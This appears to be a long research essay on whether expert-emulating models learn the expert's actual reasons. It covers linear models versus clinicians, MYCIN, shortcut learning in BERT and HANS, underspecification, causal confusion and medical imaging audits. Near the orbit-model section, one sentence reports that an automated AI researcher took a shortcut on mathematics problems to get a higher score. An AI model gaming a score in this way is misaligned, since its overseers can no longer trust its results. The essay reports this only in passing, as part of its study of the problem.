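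| Term | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Rₑ | how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses | .46 |
| Rₛ | how well a weighted sum predicts the clinician's ratings | .77 |
| G | correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums | .68 |
| C | correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | .08 |

The first part is the accuracy the clinician gets from doing something like adding. With the typical values it comes to .68 × .46 × .77, or about .24. The second part is the accuracy that comes from noticing real patterns that a sum would miss, and it comes to about .05. (The total is slightly above .28 because the values are rounded averages.)

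The formula applies its weights with perfect consistency, so Rₛ drops out and its validity is simply G × Rₑ, or .31. Replacing the clinician with the formula raises the first part by about .07 and loses the second part, which was .05. The clinicians picked up something beyond a weighted sum, but they lost more through inconsistency. Goldberg attributes this inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which lead people to judge the same profile differently on different days.

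The formula did better than its clinician in 86% of the 29 pairs, and any clinician who did better than the formula did so by a small margin. Results varied between hospitals. The typical formula did better than the typical clinician in five of the seven samples, but in one sample of 181 patients it scored only .13, compared with .20 for the typical clinician.

Goldberg then tested the formulas on patients he hadn't used to fit them. When he fitted them on half of the patients and tested them on the other half, the formulas again did better than the clinicians in 86% of comparisons. The figure was 79% when he used a seventh of the patients for fitting, and 72% when he used a tenth, which was only 86 patients. This is good evidence that the formulas were not just overfitted to the original patients. But Goldberg divided the pool by taking every second profile, every third and so on, so the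 new patients came from the same sources as the old ones and were familiar questions in the terms used here. He did not test formulas fitted at one hospital on patients from another.

The typical formula's predictions correlated .77 with the clinician's ratings, and its departures from those ratings were improvements on balance. Scoring the formula on how often it matched the clinician's verdicts would have penalized it for avoiding the clinician's lapses, so maximum agreement with the expert may not be the best goal for an emulation.

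Fitting a formula to an expert's judgments removes only lapses. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, the simulation will weight it wrongly too. If the laboratory were one of the cues, a formula fitted to the researcher who dislikes a rival laboratory would penalise that laboratory every time, even when she would have forgotten to. Averaging clinicians' ratings also removes lapses. The mean rating of all 29 clinicians had a validity of .35, and fitting a formula to it lowered this to .33.

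### Why crude weights do nearly as well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested whether the formula extracts the expert's wisdom and discards the noise. He compared the fitted formulas with sums whose weights had nothing to do with the expert. For each of five studies, he and Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the signs so that each cue counted in the sensible direction. They also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

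| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better than both in every study. So the experts' particular weights contributed very little compared with choosing the right cues, giving them the right signs, and adding them consistently.

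Weighted sums of the same cues tend to be similar even when the weights differ. Suppose two cues are uncorrelated and equally variable, and one person gives the first cue double weight while another gives the second double weight. They disagree fourfold about the cues' relative importance, but their totals still correlate at .80. If the cues themselves correlate at .50, the totals correlate at about .93. Dawes describes the best set of weights as a "flat maximum" because moderate changes to the weights in any direction reduce accuracy only slightly.

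The ellipse experiment shows that a formula can closely match the true values even when its form is wrong. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and greyness, using the rule ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the values of those features. This rule multiplies features, yet a plain sum with equal weights correlated .97 with it. The sum still misses some differences. Feature values of 4, 1 and 1 have the same sum as 2, 2 and 2, but the rule gives 9 for the first ellipse and 12 for the second.

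In Dawes's account, experts contribute by knowing what to look for. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived. A formula using the doctors' codings did predict survival, so the doctors had identified relevant features but couldn't combine them into a rating that predicted survival.

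The accuracy of formulas is strong evidence that the expert's reasoning isn't always needed. Dawes searched the literature and found no study in which clinical judgment beat statistical prediction when both had the same codable information. He knew of one published exception to the narrower finding that formulas fitted to experts' judgments beat the experts themselves. In that study, by Libby, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the firms, and formulas fitted to their predictions were right about 72%. After Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the loan officers they were fitted to. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

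If a hospital wants accurate verdicts on a familiar kind of case, and experts have already told it which cues matter and in which direction, reconstructing how an expert weighs those cues would waste effort and could even make the verdicts worse.

The same finding makes a high correlation with an expert's judgments much weaker evidence that a formula weighs the cues as she does. Formulas with quite different weights can all match her judgments closely, as long as they use the right cues with the right signs.

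### Broken legs

All of these comparisons gave the formula and the expert the same list of cues. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* prompted much of this research, described how a formula can fail when something not on the list matters. In his example, a sociologist has a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight from his age, his academic field and how introverted he is. The formula gives a probability of 90%. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken his leg, and no sensible person would keep the 90% estimate after learning that.

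Adding a cue for broken legs wouldn't help much. Hardly anyone in the sociologist's records would have had one, so regression couldn't give the cue a reliable weight, and it wouldn't cover other kinds of exception. But a person who knows that going to the cinema means getting there can recognise an exception without having seen one like it.

Meehl thought people should override formulas very seldom. Suppose, for example, that the formula is right on 90% of ordinary evenings, and one evening in 200 involves something like a broken leg. A person who overrides it on that evening alone gains one correct prediction. If she also overrides it on nine ordinary evenings because she mistakenly thinks she sees a similar reason, she spoils about eight correct predictions and fixes about one. Overall, she makes about six fewer correct predictions than if she had left the formula alone.

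Dawes saw a hospital in Ann Arbor give up Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had identified a clinician who made fewer. He also points out that when places are limited, a university that makes an exception for a low-scoring applicant with a special talent turns away a higher-scoring one, whose talents nobody may have looked into.

The advice to trust the formula is convincing as long as broken legs, the exceptional cases a formula doesn't account for, are rare. In Goldberg's study, a formula that was wrong about one such patient in 200 would have lost almost nothing in validity, so studies of this type can't show how well a formula predicts for these patients. Exceptions may not be rare on new questions. If the funding body starts accepting proposals for computer simulations, every one of them could be an exception to a formula fitted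 to laboratory studies, and the evidence for trusting the formula doesn't cover them.

### A rule without its reason

A copy made of the expert's own rules can have the same problem. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. They worked with physicians to write down the physicians' knowledge as if-then rules, rather than fitting weights to their verdicts. Clancey (1981) notes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN had succeeded in several formal evaluations, which suggested that its rules would also be good material for teaching medical students, but the rules turned out to be surprisingly hard to teach from.

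One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight but leaves out the reasons. Clancey gives them in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, and people don't want black teeth.

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children did not include the reason for it, which is that the drug can discolour their teeth. For most children this omission makes no difference. But if a child has a life-threatening infection that tetracycline would treat, a doctor who knows the reason can see that saving her life matters more than preventing discoloured teeth, and can deliberately break the rule. MYCIN had no information about teeth to weigh against the child's life, so it had no basis for making an exception.

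Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from the San Joaquin Valley. Doctors would normally expect such patients to have travelled to the valley, but these had not. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. The cases broke the usual rules, but a doctor who understood the mechanism behind those rules, that infection comes from contact with the fungus, could work out what had happened.

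Many of MYCIN's rules had a number attached for how strongly the evidence supported a diagnosis. According to Clancey, these numbers generally combined how probable the diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment. If a new drug made a dangerous infection easy to treat, the importance would change but the probability wouldn't, and nobody could tell from the number how much of it to revise.

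Experts can't always supply the missing reasons when asked. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting conscious steps. The link between tetracycline and teeth is the same for every child, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to think about it each time. Some of the reasons doctors are taught are also false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria eat glucose, as a way to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful.

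In ordinary cases, MYCIN's bare rule may be quite close to the reasoning the doctor actually uses, because she also goes straight from the child's age to a different drug. But when a case is strange, she can often fall back on the reason for the rule. Comparing reasons on familiar questions could miss this difference entirely, since the reason for the rule plays no part in either answer. To detect the difference, a tester would need a case in which the rule conflicts with its purpose.

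Looking back a decade later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, was less confident that a rule has one objective justification that engineers could simply add. People can find any number of rationales for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances of its use. He also noticed that when a rule of thumb is replaced with the conditions that justify it, the program needs more information and may fail to apply the rule where it would have been useful. A program that barred tetracycline only after weighing the harm to the teeth against the danger of the infection would need an estimate of that danger, which may not be available early in an illness.

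## Experiments in which the right reasoning is known

Nobody could work out what share of the doctors' reasons MYCIN contained, because nobody had a complete list of those reasons. The same is true of almost any expert. Some researchers avoid this problem by replacing the expert with a rule they made up, so that they know all the reasons behind each label. They generate cases, label them using the rule, train a system on them, and then test which parts of the rule it has learned.

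### A benefit with six conditions

In 1993, Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on AI and law, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. To qualify, an applicant has to meet all six of these conditions:

- be at least 60 if a woman, or at least 65 if a man
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
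- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient

He trained small neural networks on 2,400 made-up applicants, half of them eligible, each described by 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. The networks classified about 99% of new applicants correctly but hadn't properly learned the conditions on age and distance. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and got much the same result.

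A network can ignore two of the six conditions and still classify 98.95% of the original cases correctly, because ineligible applicants rarely fail only one. On average, they failed 4.1. Suppose an applicant is too young and the other facts about her are random. She has a 19% chance of having paid enough contributions, a 50% chance of being the patient's spouse, a 50% chance of being in the UK, and about a 30% chance of having little enough capital. Her chance of meeting all four of these conditions is 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 1.4%, so a network that ignores age will still reject nearly everyone who is too young.

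Steging and colleagues tested each condition separately, using test sets in which only that condition varied and every applicant met the other five. They also redesigned the training cases so that each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of their simplest network.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Test where ineligible applicants fail only one condition | Test where only the age condition varies | Test where only the distance condition varies |
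|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 redesigned | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

In the distance test, half the applicants qualify, so a network can score 50% by approving everyone. In the age test, rejecting everyone would score 57.5%, more than the network scored after training on 2,400 ordinary cases. Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases helped a little. Redesigning the cases helped far more, but it lowered the score on the ordinary test from 99.8% to 99.6%, so anyone choosing between the two larger networks by that score would have picked the one that had barely learned two of the conditions.

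Networks can score well even on the harder test after learning a condition badly. When Bench-Capon trained his networks on redesigned cases, they scored about 98% on that test, yet they started approving women at about 45 and men at about 50, fifteen years too early. This barely lowered the score because only about one case in twelve fails on age, and only about a quarter of those applicants fall in the fifteen-year gap. Those applicants make up about 2% of all cases, roughly the networks' whole error rate. In the replication with 50,000 redesigned cases, the networks started approving applicants at the correct ages.

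The networks could learn these conditions. When Steging and colleagues used a rule with only the age and distance conditions and removed the irrelevant facts, the networks learned both to about 98% or better, even from ordinary cases. In the full version, the other four conditions had made these two almost unnecessary.

The same thing happened with a real law, two articles of the Dutch civil code that set out when someone has a duty to repair damage they have caused. Steging and colleagues expressed the articles as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, so there are only 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on the full range of cases were perfect or nearly perfect. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about a third of the possibilities, still scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests.

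One of the five conditions is that the act must be imputable to the person, meaning that the person is answerable for it. On cases where the outcome depended only on this condition, the networks trained on 500 cases scored between 91% and 94%. A network that always found a duty to repair would have scored 87.5%. All the errors were on cases where the act was not imputable. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of these cases, although the accuracy figures imply a rate between about half and three quarters. On either figure, the networks made little use of the condition.

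A reviewer's record probably resembles Bench-Capon's ordinary cases, because a proposal without a control condition is likely to have other faults too, such as a small sample or a vague hypothesis. An emulation could therefore reject nearly all the same proposals as the reviewer while missing several of her reasons. The useful test cases are near misses, proposals that are good in every respect but one. Writing them requires knowing which respects matter to her. She can list the ones she is aware of, but nobody will write a near miss for a condition she leaves out.

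### Rules that pass the ordinary test

A rule that works on familiar questions can still fail in several ways. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies rules by how widely they work. Its example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the stars are bigger. The table shows where five possible rules would work.

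| Rule | Type of rule | Training pictures | Similar new pictures | Objects in new places | Objects of new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | not a solution | no | no | no | no |
| Memorise each training picture | overfitting | yes | no | no | no |
| Go by location | shortcut | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Count the white pixels | shortcut | yes | yes | yes | no |
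| Go by shape | intended solution | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A simple network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by location, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the stars and moons could appear anywhere. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the right feature. But a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. So a learner's design can sometimes prevent a shortcut that the training data allows.

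Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart but were actually smelling the paint. Their apparent use of colour had surprised the experimenters because rats have poor colour vision.

The last row of the table depends on what people want. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medicine, for example, people may want a system to improve on human judgement rather than follow the human rule. For an emulation, the intended solution depends on whether the aim is to find out what the researcher would think or to fund reliable studies.

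### Language models that matched words

The stars and moons are a toy example, but language models were taking similar shortcuts on a standard benchmark at about the same time. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", even though it contains all the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models did well by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words in the second.

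They also suspected two narrower versions of the shortcut. A model might answer "yes" whenever the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, and so conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. Or it might answer "yes" whenever the second sentence is a complete clause within the first, and so conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

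The training data contained 2,158 sentence pairs that supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut, about negation, while keeping the first. A few diagnostic cases in the record may therefore lead a learner to another shortcut rather than to the expert's rule.

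McCoy and his co-authors wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcuts give the right answer for only half of them. All four models they tested, including BERT, then one of the best language models, were almost perfect where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, the models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT scored 0%.

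The test was not unreasonably hard, since three linguists averaged 97% and people recruited online averaged 76%. The online participants made about as many errors where the shortcuts worked as where they failed, so their errors probably did not come from the shortcuts. BERT did well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed but did not use it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Checking that an emulation knows about control conditions would therefore be a poor test of whether its verdicts depend on them.

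McCoy and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding 30,000 new pairs like those in HANS to the training data, which made it about 8% larger. Most of the models then did very well on the test, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

To find out whether the models had only memorised the added types of sentence, McCoy and colleagues left some types out and tested the models on those. BERT did well on some unfamiliar types, such as sentences that begin with an adverb. But when the only passive sentences in the added data were ones that did not imply the second sentence, BERT misjudged every passive sentence that did. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive sentence never implies the second sentence.

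### One hundred copies of the same model

The result for BERT came from a single trained model, and another could have turned out differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on the same sentence pairs. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer.

Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary pairs, so those scores could not have predicted how much the copies would differ on HANS pairs. Scores ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS pairs that swapped the subject and the object, and from 4% to 76% when the first sentence contained a phrase such as "behind the manager". Across all the pairs where the word-overlap shortcut failed, scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

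Some copies scored near zero on subject–object swaps while others got most of them right, and measuring shared errors on ordinary pairs would not have revealed this difference either. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of ordinary pairs. At 84% accuracy, chance agreement is about 73%, so kappa, the measure of shared errors, is at least (0.931 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731), or about 0.74. A value that high would normally suggest that the copies had a strategy in common.

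This is partly because some questions are hard for every copy. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary pairs wrong, and some of those 526 are probably mislabeled.

A later study of the copies' internal workings, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), reported that the copies that did relatively well used the structure of the sentence, while the others treated it more like an unordered collection of words. So the same training procedure had produced models that gave nearly the same answers for different reasons.

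In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different systems that do about equally well on familiar questions. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days the person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, or if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

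D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in language models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They trained BERT from scratch five times and then trained each version for the task 20 times, changing only the random choices. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate.

D'Amour and colleagues then gave the models sentences in which the pronoun could refer to a person identified by profession or to someone else. The rest of the sentence made the answer clear, so the pronoun's gender should not have mattered. For each profession, they measured how much changing the pronoun's gender changed the model's answer, and correlated this with the share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models and was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy. All the models relied on gender stereotypes to some extent, but random choices in training affected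 how much.

Some evidence suggests that larger models and more data help. D'Amour and colleagues also compared two image-recognition networks on photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions. The larger network, which had trained on far more pictures, correctly identified about 52% of the objects, compared with 26% for the smaller one. Two copies of the larger network disagreed on 25% of these photographs, compared with 51% for two copies of the smaller one. But copies of the larger network disagreed on only 6% of ordinary photographs, so ordinary tests still missed most of the differences between them.

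This suggests an easy way to test an emulation. An engineer could train ten emulations on the same record and ask the researcher about the proposals on which they disagree. The engineer would not need to know her rule beforehand. But this wouldn't find a shortcut that all ten emulations share. In the BERT experiment, none of the 100 copies scored above 4% on passive sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails, so they almost always agreed on the same wrong answer.

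### When a closer match makes a worse driver

An underspecified procedure can produce either the right rule or a shortcut, because both do equally well on familiar questions. Sometimes the shortcut does better, so choosing the system that best matches the expert means choosing the shortcut. This can happen when a system imitates someone's actions and can see traces of what that person has just done.

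In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard covered. When the light is on in the recordings, the driver is usually still braking a moment later, so the light predicts braking well, and the first network learns to brake when it is on. But when this network drives, the light comes on only if it has already braked, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian and drives worse than the second network, which has less information.

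*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes this as a classic example of causal confusion, but it is a thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they added a small number to the screen that showed the player's previous move. Networks that could see the previous move needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that couldn't, or never did as well. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but played the game worse.

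De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't. But when the networks drove, the one that received the path covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, although these counts varied a lot).

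Something similar could easily happen with an emulation of a researcher. Suppose the researcher asks for a detailed budget only after she has decided to accept a proposal, and an engineer trains the emulation on the complete file for each past proposal. The emulation could learn to accept proposals that include a detailed budget. It would match her verdicts almost perfectly on past files the engineer held back for testing, but it would reject every new proposal, because nobody has asked for the budget yet.

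The engineer could fix this by removing everything dated after the decision. Such clues are harder to remove from the record of a long project, where earlier decisions legitimately belong. If the researcher usually sticks with a method because it keeps working, an emulation may learn to stick with whatever method it used last, even after that method stops working.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the right inputs by first training one network to work with any combination of its inputs switched off, so that it contains a candidate rule for every combination. MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, has three inputs and therefore eight candidates. They then identify the right candidate either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidates' actions differ most, or by running the candidates on the task and comparing their scores.

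Both methods identified the right inputs in the two control tasks. Letting the candidates play took tens of attempts. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot. In the Atari games, letting the candidates play helped, but asking the expert didn't. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for a good score.

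This approach is promising for an emulation because it uses the researcher's time only on questions that distinguish between candidate rules. However, it requires a list of inputs that can be switched off separately. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs together, the method did worse. The text of a research proposal is not divided into such inputs, so someone would first have to decide what they are.

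### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the fact that they move in ellipses, without knowing why they do. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, which also accounts for much that Kepler's laws don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sequence model would arrive at Newton's explanation.

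Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It had to predict a planet's next position from its past ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the model a new task, predicting the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They gave the model a few correct answers to learn from and had it predict the rest. A model that already represented the masses and distances should have needed few examples, but this one did badly.

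They also trained the model to predict forces in a larger set of solar systems and used a computer search to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and didn't involve distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from all five samples, so the task was feasible.

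Vafa and colleagues trained several models on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and the moves the models predicted were nearly always legal. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often got the board wrong, but the incorrect board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves.

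An emulation trained only on decisions to accept or reject might do the same. If the researcher rejects one proposal because it has no control and another because it is unethical, this training does little to teach the emulation to distinguish the two flaws. The distinction would matter if someone asked the emulation how to improve the proposals.

Learning to predict moves still helped with other questions. A transformer trained to predict moves could then learn to tell which player had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. Types of model whose predictions on new tasks depended more on the actual board also tended to do better on such questions. So partial reason agreement can be valuable, even if the model doesn't represent the whole board.

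Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models had to predict the remaining values. The rule is easy to confirm once guessed. In the paper's example, multiplying the force by the square of the distance gives about 0.0212 at each of the first two known points. But most of the models' predictions were poor.

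Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this is weak evidence about current ones. A model could also think of the right law and still do badly, because filling in hundreds of numbers in one answer takes careful arithmetic. More recent models do take shortcuts in at least some settings, as Anthropic's automated researcher did on the mathematics problems. But that shortcut was a way to get a higher score, so it doesn't show how often current models misread the reasons behind an expert's verdicts.

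### When the different reasoning is also sound

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit model had failed, and found that a similar model can learn a good method that isn't Newton's. Failing to learn Newton's method therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned only a collection of tricks.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how the original model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own code, without indicating which intervals were adjacent. The model had to learn this from the data and learned it only roughly, which made distances hard to work out. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes.

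With these changes, the method the model learned depended on how many past positions it could see. When it could see only two, its method resembled Newton's, and Liu and colleagues could read the force of gravity from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it could see 100, its method resembled Kepler's, and they could read the dimensions of the ellipse about equally well, but the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9).

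The model that resembled Kepler made better predictions. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions is not much affected by a small error in one of them. A model that uses only two positions has to estimate the planet's speed from the difference between them, so a small error in either can make the whole predicted orbit wrong. The model that resembled Kepler is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know where a single planet will be, even though it doesn't use Newton's law.

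Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based model would do well in situations unlike those in its training, but they don't test this. A good test would be a solar system with two planets heavy enough to pull each other off course. Their paths would no longer be exact ellipses, so a model that continues an ellipse would mispredict them. A model that works from forces might do better, although it would also have to account for the second planet's pull, which neither model had to do in training.

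The models also may not use the quantities that Liu and colleagues found inside them, because the force could be readable from a model's internal activity without affecting its predictions. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by testing how their model answered new questions, but they could only test for explanations they had thought of. One could test whether the short-memory model uses forces by changing the force represented inside it and checking whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

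## Audits of medical systems that scored as well as doctors

Medical AI systems can learn misleading cues that their developers didn't plant in the data. Several systems scored about as well as doctors on a standard test before auditors found that they relied on the wrong information. Auditors can test a system at another hospital, where a misleading cue may no longer accompany the disease. They can also remove or alter part of a case and see whether the answer changes. If the system explains its answers, doctors can grade the explanations.

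### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In 2017, the developers of CheXNet, a neural network, announced that it detected pneumonia on chest X-rays as well as radiologists. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained the same type of network on X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on new patients from both hospitals and on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The three sources together supplied 158,323 X-rays.

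Their measure was the AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the two original hospitals pooled, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

It also had an AUC of only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Much of its success on the pooled patients therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861.

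A second network could identify the hospital from 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because the network could identify it from most individual regions of an NIH image.

This showed that a network could recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia detector did so. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

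| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the original hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on patients from the hospitals where it was trained and the worse it did in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original fall from 0.931 to 0.815, which could partly reflect differences in how the hospitals labelled their X-rays. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at just one of the hospitals also did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

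### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then gave away the answer. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.)

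DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. One dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The other had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from one region of Spain. For one set of networks, the AUC fell from 0.992 on data from the same dataset they were trained on to 0.76 on the other dataset. For the other set, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing scores 0.5, so the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 removed about half of the networks' advantage over guessing.

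In one test with edited images, the researchers swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four of these raised the estimate more than the markers did. But the estimate for the positive patient fell only from almost 100% to about 99%, so the network also used other features, some of which may have been real signs of disease in the lungs.

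Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women had COVID-19 at every hospital, recognising men would help the networks predict the disease at all of them. In a more worrying example from Zech and colleagues, a network meant to detect collapsed lungs could instead learn to detect the chest tubes used to treat them. It could do well at any hospital whose records include treated patients, yet miss the patients in the emergency department who still need a tube.

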